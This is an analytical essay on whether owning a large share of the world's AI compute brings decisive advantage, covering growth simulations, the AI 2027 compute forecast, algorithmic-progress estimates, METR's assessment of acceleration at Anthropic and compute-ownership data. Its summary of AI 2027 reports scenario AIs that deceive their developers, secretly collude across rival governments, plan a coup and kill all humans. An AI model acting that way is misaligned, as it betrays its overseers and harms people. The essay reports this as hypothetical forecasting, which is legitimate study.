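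In the runs that diverge without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years is on average about 30 percent higher than the follower's. These runs count as decisive economic advantage under RAND's definition because the gap is growing, but few people would call a 30 percent lead dominance.

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, include self-improving technology. Reinvestment in hardware accounts for 80 of the others and learning from deployment for just 2. Learning alone rarely produces a gap that large because the hardware limit interrupts it, as in the example above. The gap takes about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold with self-improving technology, and usually longer by the other routes.

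### How much depends on one range

The values of a range from −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assume self-reinforcing progress from the start. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reach a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the other 1,500. The lead shrinks in more than half of those 1,500 runs and in none of the 2,500. Someone who expects technology gaps to close over time could therefore cite the same simulation as evidence that the follower will probably catch up.

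The upper limit of 0.50 has no historical precedent, so Sytsma derived it from estimates of AI software progress. Software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumed that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year. Sytsma also assumed that half of the software progress would matter for the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap after copying. Multiplying 4.2 by these two fractions gives about 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down.

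The figure of a quarter is little more than a guess. If only a tenth survived copying, the upper limit would be about 0.21, and self-reinforcing progress would occur in about two fifths of the runs instead of five eighths. Progress in those runs would also be slower, so fewer of them would reach a hundredfold gap in 20 years. The percentages in the table therefore aren't real-world probabilities, and Sytsma warns against reading them as forecasts.

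The model also assumes that catching up gets no easier as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did get easier, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing endlessly. The model further assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want.

### What the follower can still do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still act once the leader's income was five times its own. Sytsma took each run that had ended in a hundredfold gap and restarted it from the point where the gap was fivefold, with some of the parameters changed.

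The changes represent two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supply chains and infrastructure it needs to expand. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on which suppliers those countries trust. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

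| Policy and strength | With self-improving technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0 percent | 30.1 percent |
| Denial, medium | 6.2 percent | 67.5 percent |
| Denial, strong | 11.5 percent | 92.8 percent |
| Containment, weak | 0.3 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 percent | 14.5 percent |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 percent | 19.3 percent |

Strong denial works better when it begins earlier. With self-improving technology, it prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it begins while the income gap is still small, and delays the rest by little more than a year.

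The results without self-improving technology come from only about 80 runs, so a single run moves them by more than a percentage point. The percentages with self-improving technology are low partly because Sytsma assumed small changes. Medium denial lowers *a* by 0.04, which makes it negative only if it started below 0.04, as it does in 8 percent of the positive draws. A follower that could lower *a* by 0.3 would do much better.

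Denial also works only if the poorer side can cut off the richer side's chip supply, but in American export controls the leader restricts a follower. A follower could do the same to a leader only if it controlled something the leader couldn't replace, such as ASML's chip-printing machines.

### Why the model has no 50 percent line

None of the three conditions for a widening lead includes a share of world compute or the size of the lead. A lead of 1 percent and a lead of 70 percent both grow if the relevant condition holds and both shrink if it doesn't. In Davidson's equation, by contrast, growth depends on total output, so it matters whether the rivals together are larger than the leader.

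Sytsma's model measures the income gap per person, so it leaves out countries' total size. If a country has 100 times the income per person of a rival with 20 times its population, its total output is only five times the rival's. A small country could win by Sytsma's measure and still lack the resources to dominate a large one.

The 4,000 runs also cannot show whether a minority of the compute would be enough for dominance. The leader never begins with less hardware than the follower, because the two sides start with equal hardware and the head start can only favour the leader. There is also only one follower, so no coalition can form or fall apart.

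The equations themselves do allow the leader to start with less hardware. In Sytsma's own illustration of self-improving technology, a and m are 0.1, r is 0.15, c is −0.1 and investment is fast. Suppose that the leader has a quarter of the hardware, that its rivals act as one bloc with the other three quarters, and that the two sides have equal populations and equal deployment. While hardware is scarce, the equations for technology and hardware become

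dT/dt = 0.1T + 0.1H

dH/dt = 0.15T + 0.05H

Adding two thirds of the second equation to the first shows that T + ⅔H grows at 20 percent a year. The leader pulls away if this quantity starts above zero, and the rivals pull away if it starts below zero. To pull away from rivals with three times its hardware, the leader needs technology that is better by a factor of more than 3 to the power of ⅔, or about 2.1. This is less than the required efficiency ratio of 3 because, in this example, better technology also brings in income to buy more hardware. Other parameter values would give a different factor, and a 50 percent share of the hardware would be the dividing line only if both sides had equally good technology.

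### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

A two-sided model leaves out theft, the threat of war, governments that can take over chips, and competition among companies in the same country. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) included all of these in *AI 2027*, a scenario they wrote by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its main foreign rival is a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races ahead and one in which it slows down.

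The chip quantities in the story come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projected that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That is growth of 2.25 times a year. Better chips multiply compute by about 1.35 a year and greater production by about 1.65. Dean expected the main bottlenecks to be the supply of fast memory and the packaging that joins it to the chips. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 18 million, close to Epoch AI's later estimate that chip sellers had sold about 20 million by then.

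Dean forecast that the share of the world's AI compute used by the leading company would rise from 5–10 percent to 15–20 percent. The company would own only about 6 percent of the world's compute and rent the rest of what it used. In an illustration with OpenAI as the leader at 20 percent, Google's AI development has 16 percent, xAI and China's AI development have 12 percent each, and Anthropic has 11 percent. The leader has only 1.25 times as much compute as Google, its nearest competitor, and would have to be four times as efficient as the rest of the world to match the rest of the world combined.

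Dean forecasts that by late 2027 the leading company will put 35 percent of its compute into research experiments, 22 percent into generating training data, 20 percent into training and 13 percent into serving customers. Only 6 percent will go to running the AI systems that do the research. In the summary, Dean estimates that this would be enough for about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, though the detailed tables list 600,000 copies for the last quarter of 2027. Dean describes the division of compute as a best guess and not an informed forecast.

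The number of copies of a model that a set of chips can run depends on how fast each copy runs. Dean calculated that a thousand of the specialised chips expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens (fragments of words) a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Memory limits the number of copies, and communication between chips limits their speed.

Six percent of the leading company's compute is only about 1 percent of the world's, so on Dean's figures, even a company with a small share could run an enormous staff of AI researchers. But it would lack compute for their experiments. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any human, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because OpenBrain can't test ideas fast enough. This bottleneck is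 the main reason a larger share of compute helps in the story.

### From 20 to 50 percent

In the scenario "AI 2027", American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI compute by August 2027, including 20 percent held by OpenBrain. China has 10 percent, nearly all of it used by DeepCent. China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models but is still two months behind. Its AI speeds up research tenfold, while OpenBrain's speeds it up 25-fold. At OpenBrain's pace, two months of research produces about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

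In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House draws up a plan to take computing centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain if the country's lead is in danger. The summary on the AI 2027 website mentions such a merger only in the slowdown ending. In that ending, OpenBrain finds evidence that its best AI is working against it, shuts that AI down and trains a safer but weaker replacement, which can speed up research 20-fold rather than 70-fold.

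To protect the lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The five strongest American competitors close their AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. Another 20 percent is in the United States but is left out because it is in small clusters, has other critical uses or is too hard to secure. The heads of the five companies agree in return for a place in the merged project. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the plan would be a political and legal nightmare without their consent.

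The merger lowers OpenBrain's required efficiency ratio from 4 to 1 without any new chips. Before it, American companies held 50 of the 80 percentage points of world compute that OpenBrain lacked. These companies were OpenBrain's business rivals, but the US government could put most of their compute on OpenBrain's side. Everyone outside the United States held only 30 percent combined. If they had pooled that compute against OpenBrain, it would have needed 1.5 times their efficiency before the merger and 0.6 times after it.

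The merger has a modest effect at first. By December 2027, OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the slowdown, and the two sides have about equally capable AI. OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute, up from twice. Two months later, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. Some of that difference may come from American cyberattacks, which slow Chinese progress by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent in February.

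### What a majority does and doesn't do in the story

China fears American dominance in both endings, whether or not OpenBrain has half of the world's compute. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November 2027. China's leader believes that American AI could soon bring down his government, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's 20 percent of the world's compute is enough to create this threat because its AI is improving so fast. But OpenBrain doesn't end up ruling anyone, because its AI deceives it, makes a secret deal with the Chinese AI and eventually kills all humans.

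In the slowdown ending, having half of the world's compute doesn't let the United States simply impose its will. China considers going to war, and racing ahead could lead to nuclear war. The American AI designs new robots at superhuman speed, but factories still have to build them. Converting a tenth of American car production would yield perhaps 100,000 robots a month, and production reaches a million a month only by mid-2028.

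In one scenario, the United States and China make a deal in July 2028. Their AI systems secretly negotiate its real terms, and the Chinese AI, which doesn't share its government's aims, accepts a minority of the resources in space. In 2030 the Chinese government falls in a coup that the AI systems on both sides have planned for years, and a world government under American control follows. More compute gives the American side a better bargaining position, but that side also needs the Chinese AI to betray its own government.

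The merger also puts the leading project under a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The company with a majority of the compute is by then no longer independent. Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world, and the committee's rules let every member read the others' exchanges with the AI so that none can use it to plot against the rest.

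### Assumptions behind the story

A scenario can show how one event might lead to another and include possibilities that a formula leaves out, such as a government giving one company its competitors' chips, but it gives no evidence of how likely these are. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the shares of compute, the research speeds and the decisions of the people involved. They call much of the scenario guesswork and say their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026. During 2027, the AI in their scenario goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything, and they think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, China would have years to build chip factories and data centres, and other countries would have time to combine.

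The story also assumes that no one else becomes a serious competitor. In October 2027, several governments demand a pause, but they don't pool their chips. Open models don't restrain the leaders either. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that open models trail the best ones by a year or two, about as long as the whole intelligence explosion lasts. When the leading companies' AI passes human level, open models are only somewhat better than the best of 2025. If the explosion took five or ten years, the same delay would leave the leaders with a much smaller advantage.

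Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that once AI does all the research on both sides, the side with more chips gradually gains the lead. This is the assumption that matters most for compute shares. They accept that brilliant human researchers have made up for a shortage of chips in the past, and cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. But one side's AI could also have better ideas than the other's, or find a method that needs far fewer experiments. DeepCent might then keep up with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute, and the merger would not restore the American lead.

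## Measured software progress and how much compute it can replace

*AI 2027* forecasts that the side with more chips gradually gains the lead, but this holds only if better software doesn't outweigh the chips. A developer with fewer chips can match one with more if its methods are far enough ahead. How far ahead they must be depends on how fast methods improve. Researchers have measured that rate, but with a wide margin of error.

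### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

If a new method halves the compute needed to train an equally capable model, a developer who has it can do with one chip what others need two for. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured such gains in image recognition. They found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with one forty-fourth of the operations, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over those seven years. Gains from chips and methods multiply, so together they would come to 484-fold.

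Language models are harder to compare over time, because new models get nearly full marks on old tests and old models get almost nothing on new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Their formula for a model's score on a test is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent.

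They then related capability to F, the number of operations used in training:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, so that better methods could not explain the differences in capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

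That figure is very uncertain. Only three model families had enough data to estimate k, all from Meta's LLaMA series and with four models each. LLaMA 2 implies a gain of about fourfold a year and LLaMA 3.1 about twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models that used the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

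In the same data, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and better methods alone would have given about 0.3, so methods contributed roughly half or slightly more. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

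That is a small amount of compute by world standards. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, 32,000 of them could do 10^26 operations in three months. Those chips would be 0.16 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took Kaplan's figure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that the largest Claude models probably used more compute.

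Final training runs are only part of what research requires, however, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### From months of lead to a share of the chips

Suppose that efficiency multiplies by *g* every year and that the leader is *L* months ahead of its best rival. It then gets *g*^(*L*/12) times as much from each chip. To match all its rivals' pooled chips, this must equal the required efficiency ratio, (1 − *s*)/*s*, which gives

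*L* = 12 × ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln *g*

If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, a lead of 4.6 months doubles what each chip yields, enough to offset having only a third of the compute. A lead of 7.4 months triples it, enough to offset having only a quarter. The table shows how much these lead times depend on the rate of progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lead needed with a third of compute | Lead needed with a quarter | Lead needed with 10 percent |
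|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image classifiers, 2012–2019) | 16 months | 25 months | 51 months |
| 4-fold (LLaMA 2 estimate) | 6.0 months | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 4.6 months | 7.4 months | 14.7 months |
| 9-fold (best methods) | 3.8 months | 6.0 months | 12 months |
| 20-fold (LLaMA 3.1 estimate) | 2.8 months | 4.4 months | 8.8 months |

These leads are only enough to match the rivals' combined output. If dominance required ten times that output, as in the earlier illustration, a leader with a quarter of the compute would need to be 30 times as efficient. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, that is a lead of almost two years. A leader with 60 percent of the compute would need a lead of nearly 13 months, so on that assumption even a leader with most of the compute depends heavily on its software.

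### How well the conversion holds up

The conversion applies only to advances that the leader keeps to itself. Sixfold a year is the pace of the best models from all developers together, and those developers learn a great deal from one another. A developer that used only its own discoveries would presumably progress more slowly. Suppose half of each year's progress reaches rivals at once, so the leader's private advantage grows by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year. The leader then needs 9.3 months to offset a one-third share of compute and 14.7 months to offset a quarter share. If it keeps only a tenth of its progress private, it needs almost four years for a one-third share and just over six for a quarter.

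Some methods also work better with more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. He supposes, with made-up numbers, that it makes a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. A leader with few chips would gain less from such a method than rivals with more chips would if they learned it. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether gains vary with scale, so they assumed that gains are the same at every scale.

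The gains also vary by task. The tests behind the sixfold estimate lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and different developers' models have different strengths. Given their overall capability, Claude models did better than expected on a coding test and worse than expected on one that involves images. The estimate covers only training compute. A company that can train a model with a third of the usual compute may still need as many chips as anyone else to run each copy, in which case its lead gives it no extra AI workers.

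In the capability equation, tripling compute adds about 0.18 units, or four months of progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues also found that capability closely tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long the tasks it can complete take a human. By their fit, adding 0.18 units roughly doubles the time horizon. So if a leader had a quarter of the compute and no software advantage, its rivals pooled the other three quarters, and each side put all its chips into a single training run, the leader's model could handle tasks about half as long as the rivals' model could.

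That handicap is real but not insurmountable. On the same fit, a leader with 60 percent of the compute would get a time horizon only about 29 percent longer than its rivals would get by pooling the rest. The advantage in training a single model is therefore a weak reason to treat a majority as decisive. More chips also let the leader run more copies of its models and more experiments, which may matter more.

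### Faster progress at Anthropic

All of these calculations assume a steady rate of progress, but progress has recently sped up at one leading developer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

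Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This version applies the method of Ho and colleagues. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

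Progress was already fast in the earlier period. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by models trained to reason at length. However, when Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time.

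If algorithmic progress alone went twice as fast, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold. The lead needed to make up for having only a third of the compute would shrink to 2.3 months, and the lead needed with a quarter would shrink to 3.7 months. The faster progress would help a leader with few chips only if rivals did not also catch up twice as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. Anthropic would not publish the details, and secret human discoveries like these can open a lead without any automated research.

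Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which seems doubtful when AI writes it. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't check the main conclusion or see the rate of algorithmic progress, which they would need to convert Anthropic's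 lead into a share of compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted.

### What AI agents manage on their own

METR studied a company where people and AI work together. When AI does research alone, how well it does seems to depend on how easily success can be measured. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure. In one, agents optimised language models at the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In another, they used weaker models to train stronger ones. Much AI research has no such measure, because somebody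 has to choose the hypotheses and decide what evidence would settle them.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore set a less clearly defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

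The agents had proposed sensible directions, close to those the human researchers had taken. But they abandoned these directions after tests on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the work. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second attempt at one paper, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

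Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and developers have since released stronger models. The results are compatible with METR's. An agent that can do the engineering but can't judge which questions are worth pursuing can still save a good researcher a lot of time. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

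In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect quick progress where success is easy to check, such as in making existing systems more efficient. This matters for compute shares because a leader with few chips needs efficiency most. But they don't expect such gains to lead to explosive progress. A leader that needed a new line of research would still depend on people to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

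### The software intelligence explosion

An agent that could do all of an AI researcher's job might change the rate of progress far more. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automated AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion. Better software would let a developer run more and better automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software further. RAND's simulation includes a similar feedback loop through its parameter for self-improving technology.

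The process speeds up only if each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Davidson describes a common way to estimate this:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In Ord's equation for software progress, r is λ divided by β. Progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

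Estimates of r can be too high because developers have been rapidly increasing training compute, and some new methods save more at larger scales. Davidson gives the example of a company that trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, efficiency has apparently tripled. But at the 2025 scale, the new methods might cut the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5. If research inputs had grown 2.7-fold in that year, this correction would lower r from 1.1, at which software progress would accelerate, to 0.9, at which it would slow down.

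Davidson expects the correction to be small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question, but Anthropic's redactions show why they might refuse.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. METR's figures show that progress has become faster, but a single increase in speed would also occur if AI made researchers twice as productive and then stopped improving their work.

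### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that new ideas have to be tested, which takes compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that good ideas and the chips to test them are each of little use without the other. If research is limited by experiments, the developer with the most compute for them will usually discover the most, so a large share of the chips will also lead to better software.

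How serious this is depends on how easily research labour, human or AI, can replace experimental compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for almost any shortage of the other, while below 1 a shortage of either limits progress no matter how much of the other is added. The table applies three values of the elasticity to a developer whose progress initially depends 55 percent on labour and 45 percent on compute. The last column compares this developer with pooled rivals that have three times its experimental compute.

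| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour on the same chips | Labour needed to match the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 320-fold | 1.8 times theirs |
| 1 | about 45-fold | 2.5 times theirs |
| 0.5 | 2.2-fold | No amount is enough |

Published estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of 1. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in 2025 with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their model, labour could readily replace compute. In the other, which allowed for experiments at the scale of the latest models needing more compute every year, each input needed the other. The versions differ mainly in how they define an experiment. If small tests reliably predict what will work in a large model, a developer can run many of them on few chips. If methods behave differently at scale, as in Davidson's example, the developer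 needs large tests and soon runs short of compute.

A 2026 estimate used by Tadepalli, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The elasticity of exactly 1 follows from this formula's form and is not a finding. Doubling research labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour. If Kwa is right that researchers' output has slightly more than doubled, that would explain only part of the acceleration METR found.

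Tadepalli draws a similar conclusion about METR's figure of 80 percent. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments too. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55 percent of the resulting speed-up, and 55 percent of 80 percent is 44 percent. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a developer can increase compute for experiments without training larger models.

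Better estimates will be hard to get from past data because the leading developers hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that the best remedy is to run experiments. One could, for example, give equally good research teams very different amounts of compute and compare what they discover.

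Even if experimental compute were a strict bottleneck, the rivals with the larger total wouldn't automatically have the advantage. Four developers that each have a quarter of the world's experimental compute can each run the same number of experiments. If three of them work separately and keep their results secret, they will often test the same ideas, so their combined 75 percent will produce much less than three times the knowledge of the fourth.

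## Compute shares and AI leadership in 2025 and 2026

A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but the two companies with the highest-ranked models own very little of it. Comparing who owns compute, who uses it and whose models rank highest gives a rough idea of how much a large share has helped so far.

### Owners and users

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, the chips Google designs itself. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch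 AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, which would be about half a percent of the world total.

Older figures, such as those in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's essay *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, put the United States' share of AI compute at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. They come from a count of known supercomputers by location, which covers only a small part of the world's chips. The newer figures are based on chip sales and grouped by the owner's nationality.

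Epoch AI also estimates how much compute the largest American developers use. Its newest estimates, published in September 2026, are for December 2025. The last column below divides them by the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running then.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90 percent interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15 percent |
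| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13 percent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10 percent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8 percent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5 percent |

Google DeepMind may well have used more compute than OpenAI, since their intervals overlap so much. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) widens Anthropic's interval because a competitor's estimate is not an ideal source. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and OpenAI $16.3 billion, which suggests a larger gap than the table does.

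The shares of both companies have probably grown since. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold during the year and the world's about threefold, which would raise OpenAI's share to 15 to 19 percent. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that OpenAI and Anthropic would each end the year with more than 5 gigawatts, so Anthropic may have about as much compute as OpenAI by now. On these figures, neither company has reached a quarter of the world's AI compute.

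### Who has the best models

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models on a mixture of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November 2026 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed with 60 points, one more than another Claude model. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

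So a developer can lead in capability with well under half of the world's compute. That alone is close to trivial, because no developer had a majority. The more informative finding is that the ranking of models doesn't match the ranking of developers by compute. Anthropic used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025 and is now level with it or slightly ahead. Meta's laboratory used about five sixths as much as Anthropic, but in Artificial Analysis's (2026) ranking of 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, Google held the sixth, and Meta held none of them.

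These comparisons are loose. The fleet figures are from December 2025, but the developers released the models in the second half of 2026, after Anthropic had rented much more hardware. Total compute also exaggerates the gap in research capacity. If Anthropic used 60 percent of its compute for research and training, which Dylan Patel says is typical for a leading lab, and OpenAI used half, Anthropic's research compute was about 80 percent of OpenAI's. Better methods can easily make up a difference that small, and the estimates are too uncertain to show that OpenAI had more.

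The rankings also change quickly. Google's best score rose from 50 in late October to 60 in mid-November, above the top score of 58 on the October list.

### Google's quarter

Google has owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute without dominating its rivals. DeepMind can use only some of those chips, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that a quarter isn't enough. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind's research and models use 46 percent of Google's compute, based on 35 percent of the half that goes to Google's cloud business and 57 percent of the other half. The true share could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two thirds.

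Anthropic is one of the outside customers for the rest, so part of Google's quarter share supports a developer whose best model outranks Google's own. Such arrangements are common. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from the SpaceX group, which develops the competing Grok models. The rental is part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

Google could keep its chips for itself as its contracts expire. If DeepMind could have used every chip Google was running in December 2025, about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, it would have had about twice as much compute as OpenAI. But Google would have lost its cloud income and taken chips from the advertising business that paid for them. Google's record is therefore weak evidence of what a developer could do with a full quarter of the world's AI compute.

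Google's experience is a good argument against the view that a quarter of the world's AI compute brings dominance whatever the quality of the software, but few people hold that view. Those who consider a quarter sufficient think its owner would also need to get three times as much from each chip as everyone else, and Google has shown no sign of doing that.

### How far behind the followers are

There is a clearer majority among countries. The five American companies together own about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The United States has thus had both a large majority of the chips and an unbroken lead, but it has led only by months.

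Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

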